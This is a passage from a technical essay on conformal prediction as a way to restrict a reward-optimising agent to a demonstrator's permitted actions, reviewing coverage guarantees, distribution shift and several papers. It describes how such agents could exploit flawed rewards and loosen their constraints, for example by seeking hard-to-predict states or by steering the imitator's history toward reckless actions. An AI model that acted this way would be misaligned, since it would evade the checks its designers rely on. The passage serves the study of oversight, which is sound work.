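No method that assumes only exchangeability can avoid this problem. Tibshirani and colleagues show that any test valid for every exchangeable distribution must also keep its error rate at α when the n + 1 cases are fixed and only their order is random. Every such method is therefore a test on shuffled data, as conformal prediction is. They also prove that the inverse of the true conditional density is the score that gives the smallest sets on average. For a short list of actions, this score ranks them by the demonstrator's true probabilities. The designers don't have those probabilities, so they use the imitator's, and how well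 the set keeps out bad actions depends heavily on how accurate the imitator's probabilities are.

### A driver who never swerves

Suppose there is an obstacle in the road. The demonstrator brakes with probability 0.6, slows down with probability 0.4 and never swerves. The imitator's probabilities are close to these but not exactly the same.

| Action | Demonstrator | Imitator | In the set (cutoff 0.08) | Agent with a flawed reward |
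|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes | 0 |
| Slow down | 0.40 | 0.35 | Yes | 0 |
| Swerve | 0.00 | 0.10 | Yes | 1 |

The designers have 99 calibration pairs and set α to 0.05. With the probability score, the cutoff is the fifth-smallest probability that the imitator gave to an action the driver really took, which here is 0.08. The pairs that determine this cutoff might all come from merging traffic, where good drivers do many different things, and none from states with obstacles. All three actions pass the cutoff, so coverage in this state is 100%, above the 95% the designers asked for. But the reward doesn't penalise swerving, and swerving keeps the car moving, so the agent swerves every time.

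An accurate imitator would prevent this. If each of its probabilities is within e of the demonstrator's, then for every admitted action

demonstrator(a) ≥ cutoff − e

With a cutoff of 0.08 and e = 0.02, the set can't contain an action that the demonstrator takes less than 6% of the time. In the table e is 0.10, so the bound is negative and doesn't exclude any action. Raising α might lift the cutoff above 0.10 and exclude swerving here, but the designers would have to know how large e is, and the imitator might assign swerving a probability of 0.15 at the next obstacle.

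For common situations, the recordings can help. If the driver met 200 similar obstacles and never swerved, a true swerving rate of 10% can be ruled out, because the chance of seeing no swerves would be below one in a billion. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1.5%. Checking the imitator's probabilities against frequencies like these and correcting them would probably do more to keep swerving out of the set than conformal calibration does. But this requires many similar states, and an imitator is most likely to be wrong about states that rarely appear in the recordings.

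### A 95% guarantee that fails in every emergency

The permitted set can also leave out the demonstrator's action every time a rare state occurs, because the coverage guarantee is only an average over states. Suppose that 5% of cases are emergencies in which a car has stopped ahead and the demonstrator always brakes hard. The imitator was trained on few emergencies, so it gives braking hard a probability of 0.01. It gives holding speed 0.70 and easing off 0.27, and these two actions form the permitted set. If the set contains the demonstrator's action in every ordinary case, coverage is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%, which meets a 95% guarantee.

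Both errors occur in every emergency, because the set excludes braking hard and admits holding speed. Even an agent with a perfect reward function would hit the stopped car. A soft constraint would let the agent brake hard and take a penalty.

In practice, the prediction set could easily leave out the demonstrator's action in every emergency. Suppose the imitator gives that action a higher nonconformity score in any emergency than in any ordinary case. With 99 calibration pairs and α = 0.05, the set then leaves out the action in every emergency whenever four or fewer of the pairs come from emergencies. If 5% of cases are emergencies, that happens in about 44% of calibration samples.

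The designers might ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of all states. Barber and colleagues show that an ordinary conformal method achieves this when run at a miscoverage level of αδ, where α is the miscoverage allowed within each group (here 5%). If the set misses at most αδ of all cases, it can't miss more than α of the cases in a group of size δ or larger. For groups as small as 5%, this means 99.75% coverage overall, which takes at least 399 calibration pairs. With exactly 399, the cutoff is the lowest probability that the imitator assigned to any of their actions, so one very unusual manoeuvre on a roundabout would set the cutoff for every other state.

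Their main theorem applies when answers are numerical, such as a steering angle, and states never repeat exactly. Under those conditions, any method that protects all groups of size δ must produce sets about as wide, on average, as this crude solution does. Guarding against wrong exclusions in rare states therefore widens the set in every state, and the added actions may include swerving. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility proofs for estimating the mean or the median outcome in each state.

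The theorem does not apply to separate thresholds for groups named in advance, but rare groups require a lot of data. The designers would have to record about 380 pairs in total to collect the 19 emergency pairs needed for a 5% threshold. Someone also has to define an emergency in terms of what the agent can observe.

Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups. They compute a threshold for each sufficiently large group that contains the current state and use the most permissive one. How well this works depends on how complex the collection of groups is, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can split in every possible way.

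If each group contains all states within some distance of a given state, the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements that describe a state. A colour image of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 measurements, so another of their theorems rules out any real improvement on the crude solution with fewer than 3,750 recorded images, including those used for training. A state described by speed, gap and lane position would need far less data.

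### The demonstrator's draw and the agent's pick

Even without emergencies, two agents could take wrong actions at different rates under the same coverage, because coverage concerns the demonstrator's action and each agent picks its own. Suppose there are 1,000 states with three permitted actions each, and 100 of the sets contain one wrongly admitted action. An agent that chose at random within the set would take a wrong action in 3.3% of states, since 100 of the 3,000 permitted actions are wrong. An agent whose flawed reward ranks those actions first would take one in 10% of states.

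What the designers want is closer to

P(the demonstrator might take a | the agent picks a) ≥ 1 − α

For swerving in the table, this probability is zero while coverage is 100%.

Two papers from 2026 do give guarantees about the action an agent picks, although their sets contain possible outcomes instead of permitted actions. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) studies decisions in which each action leads to its own outcome. Suppose a doctor has a separate 90% prediction set for the result of each of two treatments, and picks the treatment whose worst predicted result is better. A set that misses a bad reaction makes its treatment look safe, so the doctor tends to pick treatments with faulty sets. If the two sets fail for different patients, the set for the chosen treatment can fail for 20% of patients. With six treatments, the figure could reach 60%.

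Zheng and Jin instead require 1 − α coverage for the outcome of the action the decision rule chooses. Their method first learns the rule and fixes it. It then calibrates only on past cases in which the recorded action matches the rule's choice, and weights each case by the inverse of that action's probability. They tested it on a marketing experiment that emailed a random subset of 64,000 customers. Coverage stayed near the target, and the method guaranteed higher utility than one that ignored the email's effect.

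Those records suited the method because people had been randomly assigned to get an email or not. A careful driver's records contain no swerving, so there would be no data to calibrate on if the rule selected swerving.

In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that sees a patient's X-ray, builds a set of possible diagnoses and takes the action whose worst outcome over that set is least bad. They ask for coverage of at least 1 − α among the cases in which the agent picks each action. Coverage averaged over all decisions could be high even if it were low for a dangerous treatment, because many of the other decisions involve harmless ones. They calibrate a separate threshold for each action and prove that the guarantee holds for exchangeable cases.

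They tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions, using α = 0.05 and 40 random seeds. It was the only method to reach the target for every action, and it made fewer critical errors than the alternatives. It ordered quarantine for 2.72% of patients, while the other methods never did. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, so about 70% of the diagnoses in a typical set were wrong.

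Those wrong diagnoses do little harm because the agent prepares for the worst diagnosis in the set, and an extra one can only make it more cautious. But an agent with a set of permitted actions takes the one with the highest reward, so an extra action can only give it more ways to exploit a mistake in the reward.

### What the pessimistic imitator controls instead

The pessimistic imitator restricts actions the demonstrator wouldn't take, so an agent within its KL budget can't swerve, though it may have to ask for help when the demonstrator would brake. This limit holds only if one of the imitator's candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly, whereas conformal coverage requires only that the cases be exchangeable.

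Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid because, as with the two models of driving in snow, the same recordings can fit a driver who would never swerve and one who sometimes would. A method that learns only from such recordings has to assume something about the demonstrator or leave the decision to somebody else. Truncation rules for language models that try to exclude impossible tokens also depend on assumptions about the model's errors.

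If a designer mainly worries about a flawed reward, allowing an action that should be excluded is more dangerous than excluding one that should be allowed. The pessimistic imitator's guarantee is more relevant to that error, although conformal prediction's guarantee is more believable. If demonstrations were the only data available, the greater relevance of the imitator's guarantee would be reason enough to reject hard conformal sets.

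### Calibrating on bad behaviour

The best defence of conformal prediction is that designers can calibrate it on examples of bad behaviour. Coverage applies to whatever the calibration data contain, so the method can then guarantee that it catches at least a chosen share of bad behaviour.

*Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) adapts conformal prediction to tasks such as drug screening, where every wrong candidate costs money to test. The method adds candidates to the set from most to least plausible and stops at a point calibrated to keep the expected number of wrong candidates below a chosen limit. The set may then miss right answers or be empty. The paper also describes earlier work by Cauchois and colleagues that guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the set contains only right answers.

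For the driving agent, a simple version goes like this.

1. In each of n calibration states, have a person mark every action as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. Record the highest probability that the imitator gives to any unacceptable action in that state, or zero if there is none.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff.
4. In a new state, permit only actions with a probability above the cutoff.

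The proof uses the same ranking argument as before. If the new state is exchangeable with the marked ones, the plausibility of its most plausible unacceptable action is at or below the cutoff with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the set contains no unacceptable action, so whatever the agent picks from it is acceptable, even if its reward is badly wrong. With 99 marked states and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the fifth-largest recorded number. If that number is 0.15, the agent at the obstacle may brake or slow down, but not swerve.

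This guarantee is still an average over states, so unacceptable actions could be concentrated in emergencies. A poor imitator also raises the cutoff until many sets are empty, and the guarantee doesn't cover the fallback action that the agent takes then. The largest drawback is the labelling, because somebody has to judge all six actions in each state, whereas an ordinary demonstration shows one acceptable action.

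### Learning from flagged flights

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask much less of the labeller in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. A person watches a robot, usually in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The last state of every stopped run goes on a list of error states.

The method measures the distance from each listed error state to its nearest neighbour on the list, sorts these distances and uses the usual conformal rank to choose one as the radius r. Any state within r of a listed error state counts as suspected unsafe. A better version also considers the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms. Feldman and colleagues prove that the region contains at least 1 − ε of the states in which the same policy will go wrong in future, where ε is the chosen miss rate. The guarantee therefore limits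 missed errors but not false alarms, whereas a permitted set's guarantee limits how often the demonstrator's action is left out but not how often unsafe actions are let in.

The proof doesn't require separate calibration data, which helps when failures are scarce. With 25 error states, the method can enforce a miss rate as low as 1/26, or about 4%.

Their main test used a simulated quadcopter whose controller didn't know about the obstacles in the room. It crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 flagged crashes and ε = 0.2, the region worked as a warning system, triggering alerts in time to prevent all collisions in 50 test flights. In a second task, a quadcopter used a camera to steer through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. Over 20 random splits of those flights, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε.

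They then used the region, again with 25 crashes but with ε = 0.1, to change the quadcopter's behaviour, and flew each version 50 times in simulation.

| Controller | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Switches to a backup that steers towards past safe flights | 14% |
| Must stay out of the region (nearly a hard constraint) | 32% |
| Pays a smaller penalty for entering the region | 30% |
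| Switches when a learned risk estimate is too high | 50% |

The nearly hard constraint led to 16 crashes in 50 flights, compared with 7 in 50 for the backup controller, and did no better than the penalty. With so few flights, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the backup controller also did better in a larger comparison with 500 flights per setting.

The explanation matters for any hard set. The region covers the places where the original controller crashed, so a controller that always avoids it can only crash elsewhere, and the guarantee doesn't cover those crashes. In the simulations, they clustered around the corners of obstacles. The backup controller does better because the quadcopter flies as before until an alert, which keeps the region accurate up to that point, and then heads for states known to be safe.

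Feldman and colleagues also tried the backup method on a real quadcopter. One of them reviewed 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as failures, for reasons such as passing under a table or through a ladder. With ε at 0.096, the expected rate of unflagged failures was 0.52 × 0.096, or 5%. In 30 real flights, the quadcopter avoided some of the behaviour the reviewer had marked, such as flying through the ladder, although its safety score occasionally crossed the threshold.

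These results show that a reversed guarantee can work with very few labels, but each label requires someone to see the bad behaviour happen and recognise it. To keep an agent from swerving, the designers need a simulator in which it swerves and a viewer who flags it. Failures must also be common enough to collect. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs would need about 250,000 runs to produce 25 flags.

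The labelled data also has to include each type of failure. When all the labelled flights started in one half of the room, the miss rate climbed well above the 5% target as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the labelled data came from that other half, the miss rate stayed close to the target. An agent that keeps training may fail in a new way that nobody has flagged. Building the permitted set from demonstrations was attractive because it seemed to need no list of failures.

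## What happens when the agent changes the situations it meets

The coverage guarantee applies to states that are exchangeable with the calibration states, which came from the demonstrator's driving. The agent's first state each day may be exchangeable with them if the agent sets off from the same places at the same hours. But its first action affects the second state, and after a few minutes the car may be in traffic that the demonstrator would have avoided. An agent that always takes the fastest permitted action will follow other cars more closely than the demonstrator did, so it will meet more sudden braking. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the permitted set leaves out the right action in those states.

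### What can shift

In this example only the mix of states has changed, and the demonstrator would still act as before in any given state. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The demonstrator's habits can also change. After a near miss, a driver may start leaving larger gaps, so the old recordings no longer show what the driver would do. The same action can also lead to different states than before, because of snow, a new road layout, or other drivers who learn that the agent always gives way.

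No fix handles every kind of shift with little effort. Designers can reweight old recordings to match a new mix of states, whatever caused it, but old recordings contain no information about new habits. Designers can track every kind of shift by continuing to ask the demonstrator, as long as one is available.

### How quickly small changes add up

Suppose the demonstrator chooses among five actions with equal probability in every state. All five are in the permitted set, and the agent always picks the one with the highest reward. The likelihood ratio is 5 at each step, but over ten steps, or one second of driving, it is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The demonstrator would produce the agent's sequence of actions about once in 9.8 million attempts, even though it would choose each action in the sequence with probability 1/5.

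The states may change much less than this, depending on what the actions control. If the five actions are windscreen wiper speeds, they don't affect where the car goes. If they are levels of acceleration, choosing the strongest level ten times in a row brings the car to a speed that the demonstrator almost never reaches.

Misses also accumulate over a journey. If each step's set has a 95% chance of containing the demonstrator's action, and misses are independent, the sets contain every action in only 0.6% of 100-step journeys. Designers can cover the whole journey with 95% probability by using a union bound, under which the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. They would need α = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 per step, and so at least 1,999 calibration cases. Ideally, each case would come from a separate journey to keep the cases exchangeable.

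Scoring whole journeys requires less data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025), a paper on cars that react to each other, scores each recorded trajectory by its largest prediction error. For a permitted set, each journey would be scored by its most unusual action, and 19 journeys would be enough for 95% coverage. The threshold would then be the highest score among the 1,900 decisions in those journeys, so the set would probably be about as permissive as with the union bound. With both methods, the coverage still applies to a journey driven by the demonstrator, not to one driven by the agent.

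### Weighting the recordings

If the agent spends more time in traffic jams than the demonstrator did, the calibration cases from jams should count for more. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this without losing the guarantee. Let w(x) be the probability of meeting state x in use, divided by its probability in the calibration data. For a new state x, calibration case i gets the weight

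pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)]

and the new state gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration cases scoring no higher hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The new state's share counts as infinitely unusual, because nobody knows yet what the demonstrator would do there. When all the ratios are equal, this is the ordinary recipe.

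Suppose the demonstrator spends 10% of the time in jams and the agent spends 50%. The ratio of the agent's share to the demonstrator's is 5 for jams and about 0.56 for open road. Of 99 calibration pairs, 89 come from open road and 10 from jams, and the jam pairs have the ten highest scores. With α = 0.1, the unweighted threshold is the 90th-lowest score, which is the lowest jam score. The resulting sets contain the demonstrator's action in only about 9% of jams, so coverage over the agent's mix of states is about 55%. Weighting by the ratio raises the threshold to the ninth-lowest jam score, which increases coverage to about 82% in jams and 91% over all the agent's states.

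This repair reduces the effective sample size from 99 to about 36, by a common estimate that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. The new state also takes a share of the total weight. In a jam that share is 5/104.4, or 4.8%, so for any α below 4.8% the threshold is infinite and the agent may take any action.

Tibshirani and colleagues predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from 1,503 measurements, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of cases. Weighting by the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when they instead estimated the ratios by training a classifier to distinguish calibration cases from test cases. One of their two classifiers, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the test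 data, which made the ratio infinite. They had to clip its probabilities, and its prediction intervals were sometimes much longer.

These data had five measurements per case, whereas a driving agent sees camera images. Prinster and colleagues warn that estimating such ratios is ill-posed in high dimensions and that the errors nullify the guarantee. Their own method for policies mostly avoids this problem by weighting actions, whose probabilities the designers know. Large ratios are a problem even when they are exact. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example with a ratio of about 21 in one group of states and 0.99 elsewhere. That group can make up only about 0.05% of the calibration data, yet any bound based on the largest ratio effectively makes the calibration set 21 times smaller.

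The theorem also assumes that every state the agent can reach had some chance of appearing in the recordings. If the driver never used the shoulder, no recording starts with the car on it. The ratio there is infinite, so the new state takes all the weight and the threshold is infinite. This is appropriate in forecasting, where a set of all outcomes serves as a warning, but an infinite threshold for a permitted set allows every action, so the agent loses its constraint as soon as it reaches a place where the demonstrator has never been. Designers who use weights should therefore treat an infinite threshold as a signal to stop or hand over control.

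Weighting whole histories instead of states avoids the need to model the world. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the world's responses. The response probabilities are the same for both drivers, so they cancel in the weight, leaving only the ratios of action probabilities. But in the example with five equally likely actions, a recorded ten-step history gets a weight of 9.8 million if it matches the agent's choices exactly and zero otherwise. A thousand recordings almost certainly contain no match, so the threshold is again infinite.

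### When the data affect the agent

Weighting in this form also assumes that the new state is independent of the calibration data. This assumption fails if the designers train the agent on the same data, because errors in the data then affect which states the agent reaches. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their main example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then picks a new protein that the model rates highly, which favours proteins that the model overrates. They list autonomous driving as another case.

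The paper's remedy is to change the ratio used as the weight. For each calibration case and each candidate action in the new state, the method swaps the two cases, retrains the model on the altered data, and calculates how likely the retrained system would have been to choose the calibration state. The weight is that probability divided by the state's original probability. The resulting sets keep their coverage guarantee for any learning algorithm that ignores the order of the data, provided that the original data are independent draws, the demonstrator's habits stay fixed, and the original data could have contained every state the system might choose. With 99 calibration pairs and six actions, computing the weights directly requires retraining the model almost 600 times for each new state.

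An agent that keeps learning needs a further extension, because each state depends on everything that happened before it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) defines this case as

state at step t ~ P⁽ᵗ⁾(x | all earlier data), demonstrator's action ~ P(a | x)

where P(a | x) never changes. Tibshirani and colleagues had already given the general formula for such weights, which is the sum over all orderings of the data that conformal policy control has to approximate.

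Even an agent trained on separate data faces some feedback, because the calibration data determine the threshold, the threshold determines what the agent may do, and the agent's actions determine which states it meets. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows how harmful this feedback can be. Its controllers use a learned model of a machine and keep a safety margin large enough to cover the model's errors. Conformal prediction sets the margin using data from earlier runs.

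In their example, a system has to keep its position x above zero. The model predicts that a positive control input pushes x up, but it actually pushes x down. The calibration policy uses a constant negative input, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's errors in those runs are large, so conformal prediction produces a large safety margin. To keep that margin, the new controller applies a large positive input, and with the settings they plot, x crosses zero in every run. The model error exceeds the calibrated bound in every new run, although the bound was supposed to hold 90% of the time.

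They repair this by changing the controller in stages. After each stage they collect fresh runs, compute the conformal threshold q, and choose a new margin r that satisfies

r ≥ q + κ · |r − old r|

The last term allows for the extra error that changing the margin could cause, and κ measures how sensitive the errors are to the margin. If the old margin is 2, q is 1.5 and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid margin is about 1.62. The method requires a known bound on κ, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. The general formula for this bound grows exponentially with the length of the run.

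The test used a simulated robot in a maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%. A margin that was calibrated only once covered the model errors in 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating at every stage without the extra term gave 87.2%, and the full method gave 99.8%. The robot didn't hit anything in any version, even the two that fell short of the target.

Other road users can also cause this kind of shift. Binny and Dixit simulated cars that predict each other's paths and keep a conformal margin around the predictions. They calibrated the first margins on cars that kept none. Once the cars start keeping a margin, the others react, and the old calibration no longer fits. The results below are for three cars and a target of 10%.

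| Method | Positions outside the predicted region | Collisions | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated over four rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained each round | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two cars, calibrating once instead made the margin too large. It missed only 0.3% of positions against a target of 15%, and the car was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. Binny and Dixit prove that repeated calibration settles down if a change in one round's margin leads to a smaller change in the next round's margin. That condition can fail, as when the margins for three cars, with no retraining, began to move again after the fourth round.

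Both repairs rely on behaviour changing gradually with the threshold, and a hard set doesn't guarantee that. If the shoulder's score is just above the threshold, the agent never uses it. A tiny increase in the threshold admits the shoulder, and an agent with a flawed reward then uses it in every jam. No finite κ describes such a jump. A cap on the likelihood ratio changes the agent's probabilities gradually, an advantage over a hard set when designers have to recalibrate repeatedly.

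### Adjusting the threshold during use

Designers can also skip the modelling of the shift and correct the threshold whenever it turns out to be wrong. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value that changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set at step t missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size, which they set to 0.005. With a target of α = 0.1, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

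The guarantee holds for any sequence of data whatsoever. After T steps,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof shows that the working value stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the value falls below zero, the set contains everything, so it can't miss and the value rises. If the value exceeds one, the set is empty, so it must miss and the value falls. Each miss or success moves the value by a known amount, so over many steps the proportion of misses must stay close to the target.

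With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate could still be 28%. The bound guarantees a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps, or about half an hour of driving at ten decisions a second. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the whole stream. Like the marginal guarantee, it can hold even if the set misses every emergency.

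Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. Its coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90% throughout, while a fixed α failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Market data show each day whether the prediction set missed. A driving agent can find this out only if the demonstrator tells it what they would have done, which nobody can do for ten decisions a second.

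The correction also has an unwelcome effect on a permitted set, because it gives the agent more freedom where its designers understand it least. When the agent gets into trouble, the imitator predicts the demonstrator badly, the sets miss, and the threshold rises. After 23 misses in a row, starting from 0.1, every action is permitted. An agent that learns from reward over long periods could benefit from seeking states where the demonstrator's behaviour is hard to predict, because misses there would loosen its constraint later. This incentive is an inference from the update rule. Designers could remove it by having the correction trigger a handover instead of enlarging the set.

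### ConformalDAgger

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, a robot learning method that extends DAgger (dataset aggregation). DAgger addresses shifted states by training the learner on the states its own actions lead to. The learner acts, an expert labels the states it visited with the right actions, and the learner is retrained with these examples added to its data. ConformalDAgger adds a conformal interval around the robot's planned action, and the robot asks the expert to take over when the interval grows too wide.

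The expert answers only some of the time, so Zhao and colleagues adjust the threshold q directly and only after an answer:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γₜ/pₜ) · (errₜ − α) · obsₜ

Here obsₜ is 1 if the expert answers and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the probability of getting an answer. Dividing by pₜ makes rare answers count for more. If the expert answers one time in ten, each answer moves the threshold ten times as far as it would if the expert always answered.

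They prove a long-run bound like that of Gibbs and Candès. As stated, the bound can't hold in every run, because a robot might by bad luck get no answers for a long time. It is safer to read it as a claim about the average over the random choice of which steps get answers. They also reset the threshold at the start of each episode, and a simulated run lasted at most 100 steps. They acknowledge that real robots run for a limited time, and they rely on their experiments to show that the method is useful.

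In simulation, a robot learned from ten demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal. Over 15 episodes, a simulated expert also stepped in at random 20% of the time. The comparison methods were EnsembleDAgger, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. EnsembleDAgger queries the expert when several copies of the policy disagree and a safety classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ from the expert's. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger rely on such a classifier.

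When the expert switched to a new goal in the fifth episode, ConformalDAgger immediately raised the share of expert steps from about 20% to 60%, while EnsembleDAgger stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. After retraining, ConformalDAgger also followed the expert more closely. When the expert's goal did not change, all the methods performed about equally well.

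Zhao and colleagues then tested a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. The arm first learned from 50 straight-line demonstrations, and then the expert switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger queried the expert much more than EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did, and learned a clearer zigzag. LazyDAgger's queries followed a similar pattern, but not reliably in every episode, so it collected too little data.

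These results are good for a change in the demonstrator's habits, but the evidence is weaker for a shift that the agent's own actions cause. In the test closest to that kind of shift, the robot started from a new position, and ConformalDAgger did only about as well as the other methods. None of the tests had a reward that encouraged the robot to leave familiar states.

### Asking about unfamiliar states

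Unlike ConformalDAgger, which checks for surprising actions, CRSAIL, the method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, checks for unfamiliar states.

1. Train a first policy on expert data and let it run for several episodes.
2. For each state it visits, measure the distance to the K-th nearest state in the expert data. The experiments mostly used K = 5.
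3. Sort these distances and use the conformal rank at level α to choose a threshold R.
4. Let the learner finish an episode. Afterwards, ask the expert about every visited state whose distance exceeds R.
5. Add the answers to the expert data, retrain, and repeat from step 4 with the same R.

In this method, α is the share of states the learner should ask about, and it is 0.93 or 0.95 in the experiments. The learner therefore asks about nearly every state at first, then about fewer as the expert data cover more of the states it visits.

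The tests used three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The experts were trained policies, not people. ThriftyDAgger, one of the comparison methods, uses disagreement among policies and an estimate of risk to determine when to ask the expert, and aims for a set rate of questions. The table shows total questions as a percentage of DAgger's, averaged over 25 runs per task.

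| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pusher | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopper | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

CRSAIL reached at least 95% of the expert's reward in every run of the first two tasks and in 24 of 25 hopping runs. Hopping was its hardest task because the expert usually fell after a few hops, so states that led to a fall resembled those in the expert's recordings. The same problem would apply to a driving agent, because a state can be close to the recordings and still be dangerous.

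The conformal guarantee doesn't hold here, as the paper explains, because the policy keeps changing and the states within an episode depend on each other. In the pushing task, α = 0.93 led to questions about only 20% to 38% of the states. The method is meant to reduce the rate of questions in this way. Recalibrating with each new policy prevented that reduction, so the final version calibrates only once.

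Designers could almost use answers like these to recalibrate a permitted set in the agent's own states. But CRSAIL asks only about unfamiliar states, and a threshold based on those would be wrong for familiar ones. The designers should also pick some of the agent's states at random, from separate journeys, and ask the demonstrator about those. The resulting threshold would be valid for the states the agent meets while its policy stays frozen. The circular problem returns as soon as the new threshold changes the policy.

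### When the agent's history makes odd actions look normal

An imitator that reads the recent history as input can also constrain the agent less and less over time, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. The designers calibrate the threshold on histories that the demonstrator produced, but in use the agent produces them, and its actions can change the imitator's predictions, as they did in the snowstorm.

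Suppose the imitator considers two kinds of driver, a careful one with weight 0.95 and a reckless one with weight 0.05. The careful driver moves into a tight gap 6% of the time and never uses the shoulder. The reckless driver moves into the gap 90% of the time and uses the shoulder 30% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.08, the permitted set at first includes moving into the gap, which has probability 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.102, and excludes using the shoulder, which has probability 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.

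When the agent moves into the gap, the reckless driver's weight rises to 0.045/0.102, or 44%. The shoulder's probability rises to 0.44 × 0.30, about 0.13, so the permitted set now includes the shoulder. The agent got this result without taking a forbidden action, and the threshold did not change.

The silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment exploited the same tendency under a KL budget. A hard set offers more protection because it blocks any first step below the cutoff, but it doesn't block a series of steps that each look acceptable given the one before. Designers could hide the history from the imitator, though its predictions would be somewhat less accurate. This helps less when the current state shows what the agent did, as when the car is already on the shoulder. Designers could also update the imitator only on the demonstrator's own actions, as in pessimistic imitation.

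### Limiting the states instead of the actions

All these problems arise because a limit on actions controls the states only indirectly. Suppose the demonstrator takes a certain motorway exit on one journey in twenty, while the agent takes it every time but otherwise drives like the demonstrator. The likelihood ratio is 20 for that decision and 1 for all the others. Over a journey of 1,000 decisions, the KL divergence averages (log 20)/1,000, or 0.003 nats per decision, so by this measure the agent is almost identical to the demonstrator. Yet it spends the rest of every journey in a town that the demonstrator seldom visits. In the wiper example, by contrast, the ratio is 9.8 million but the car's location hardly changes.

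A direct limit on states would restore much of the coverage guarantee. If no state is more than R times as likely under the agent as under the demonstrator, and the demonstrator's habits haven't changed, then

miss rate in the agent's states ≤ R · α

because each miss can become at most R times as frequent. With R = 5, the designers could set α to 0.01 and still have 95% coverage. If they instead limit the total variation distance between the two distributions of states to d, the miss rate is at most α + d. Both bounds hold even when the calibration data influence the agent, provided that the limit holds for every threshold the data might produce. Unlike weighting, they don't require the designers to know the ratio for each state.

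As with actions, a total variation limit does little to prevent rare misconduct. With d = 0.05, the agent could spend 5% of its time on the shoulder, where the demonstrator never goes. A limit on the ratio would forbid this.

Enforcing either limit is difficult. To mask an action, the agent only has to look up its score, but to stay within familiar states it has to predict where each action leads. As a simple check, the agent could use CRSAIL's distance score and hand over control when it gets too far from the recordings, but by then the car is already somewhere unfamiliar. An earlier warning requires a model of the world, and the controller in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' example pushed the wrong way even though it was following one.

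## How large the sets are and what the agent loses

Designers want sets small enough to constrain the agent but large enough to leave it something to optimise. They control the size only indirectly, by choosing α. For a given α, the size depends on the demonstrator, the imitator and the score.

### What makes a set large

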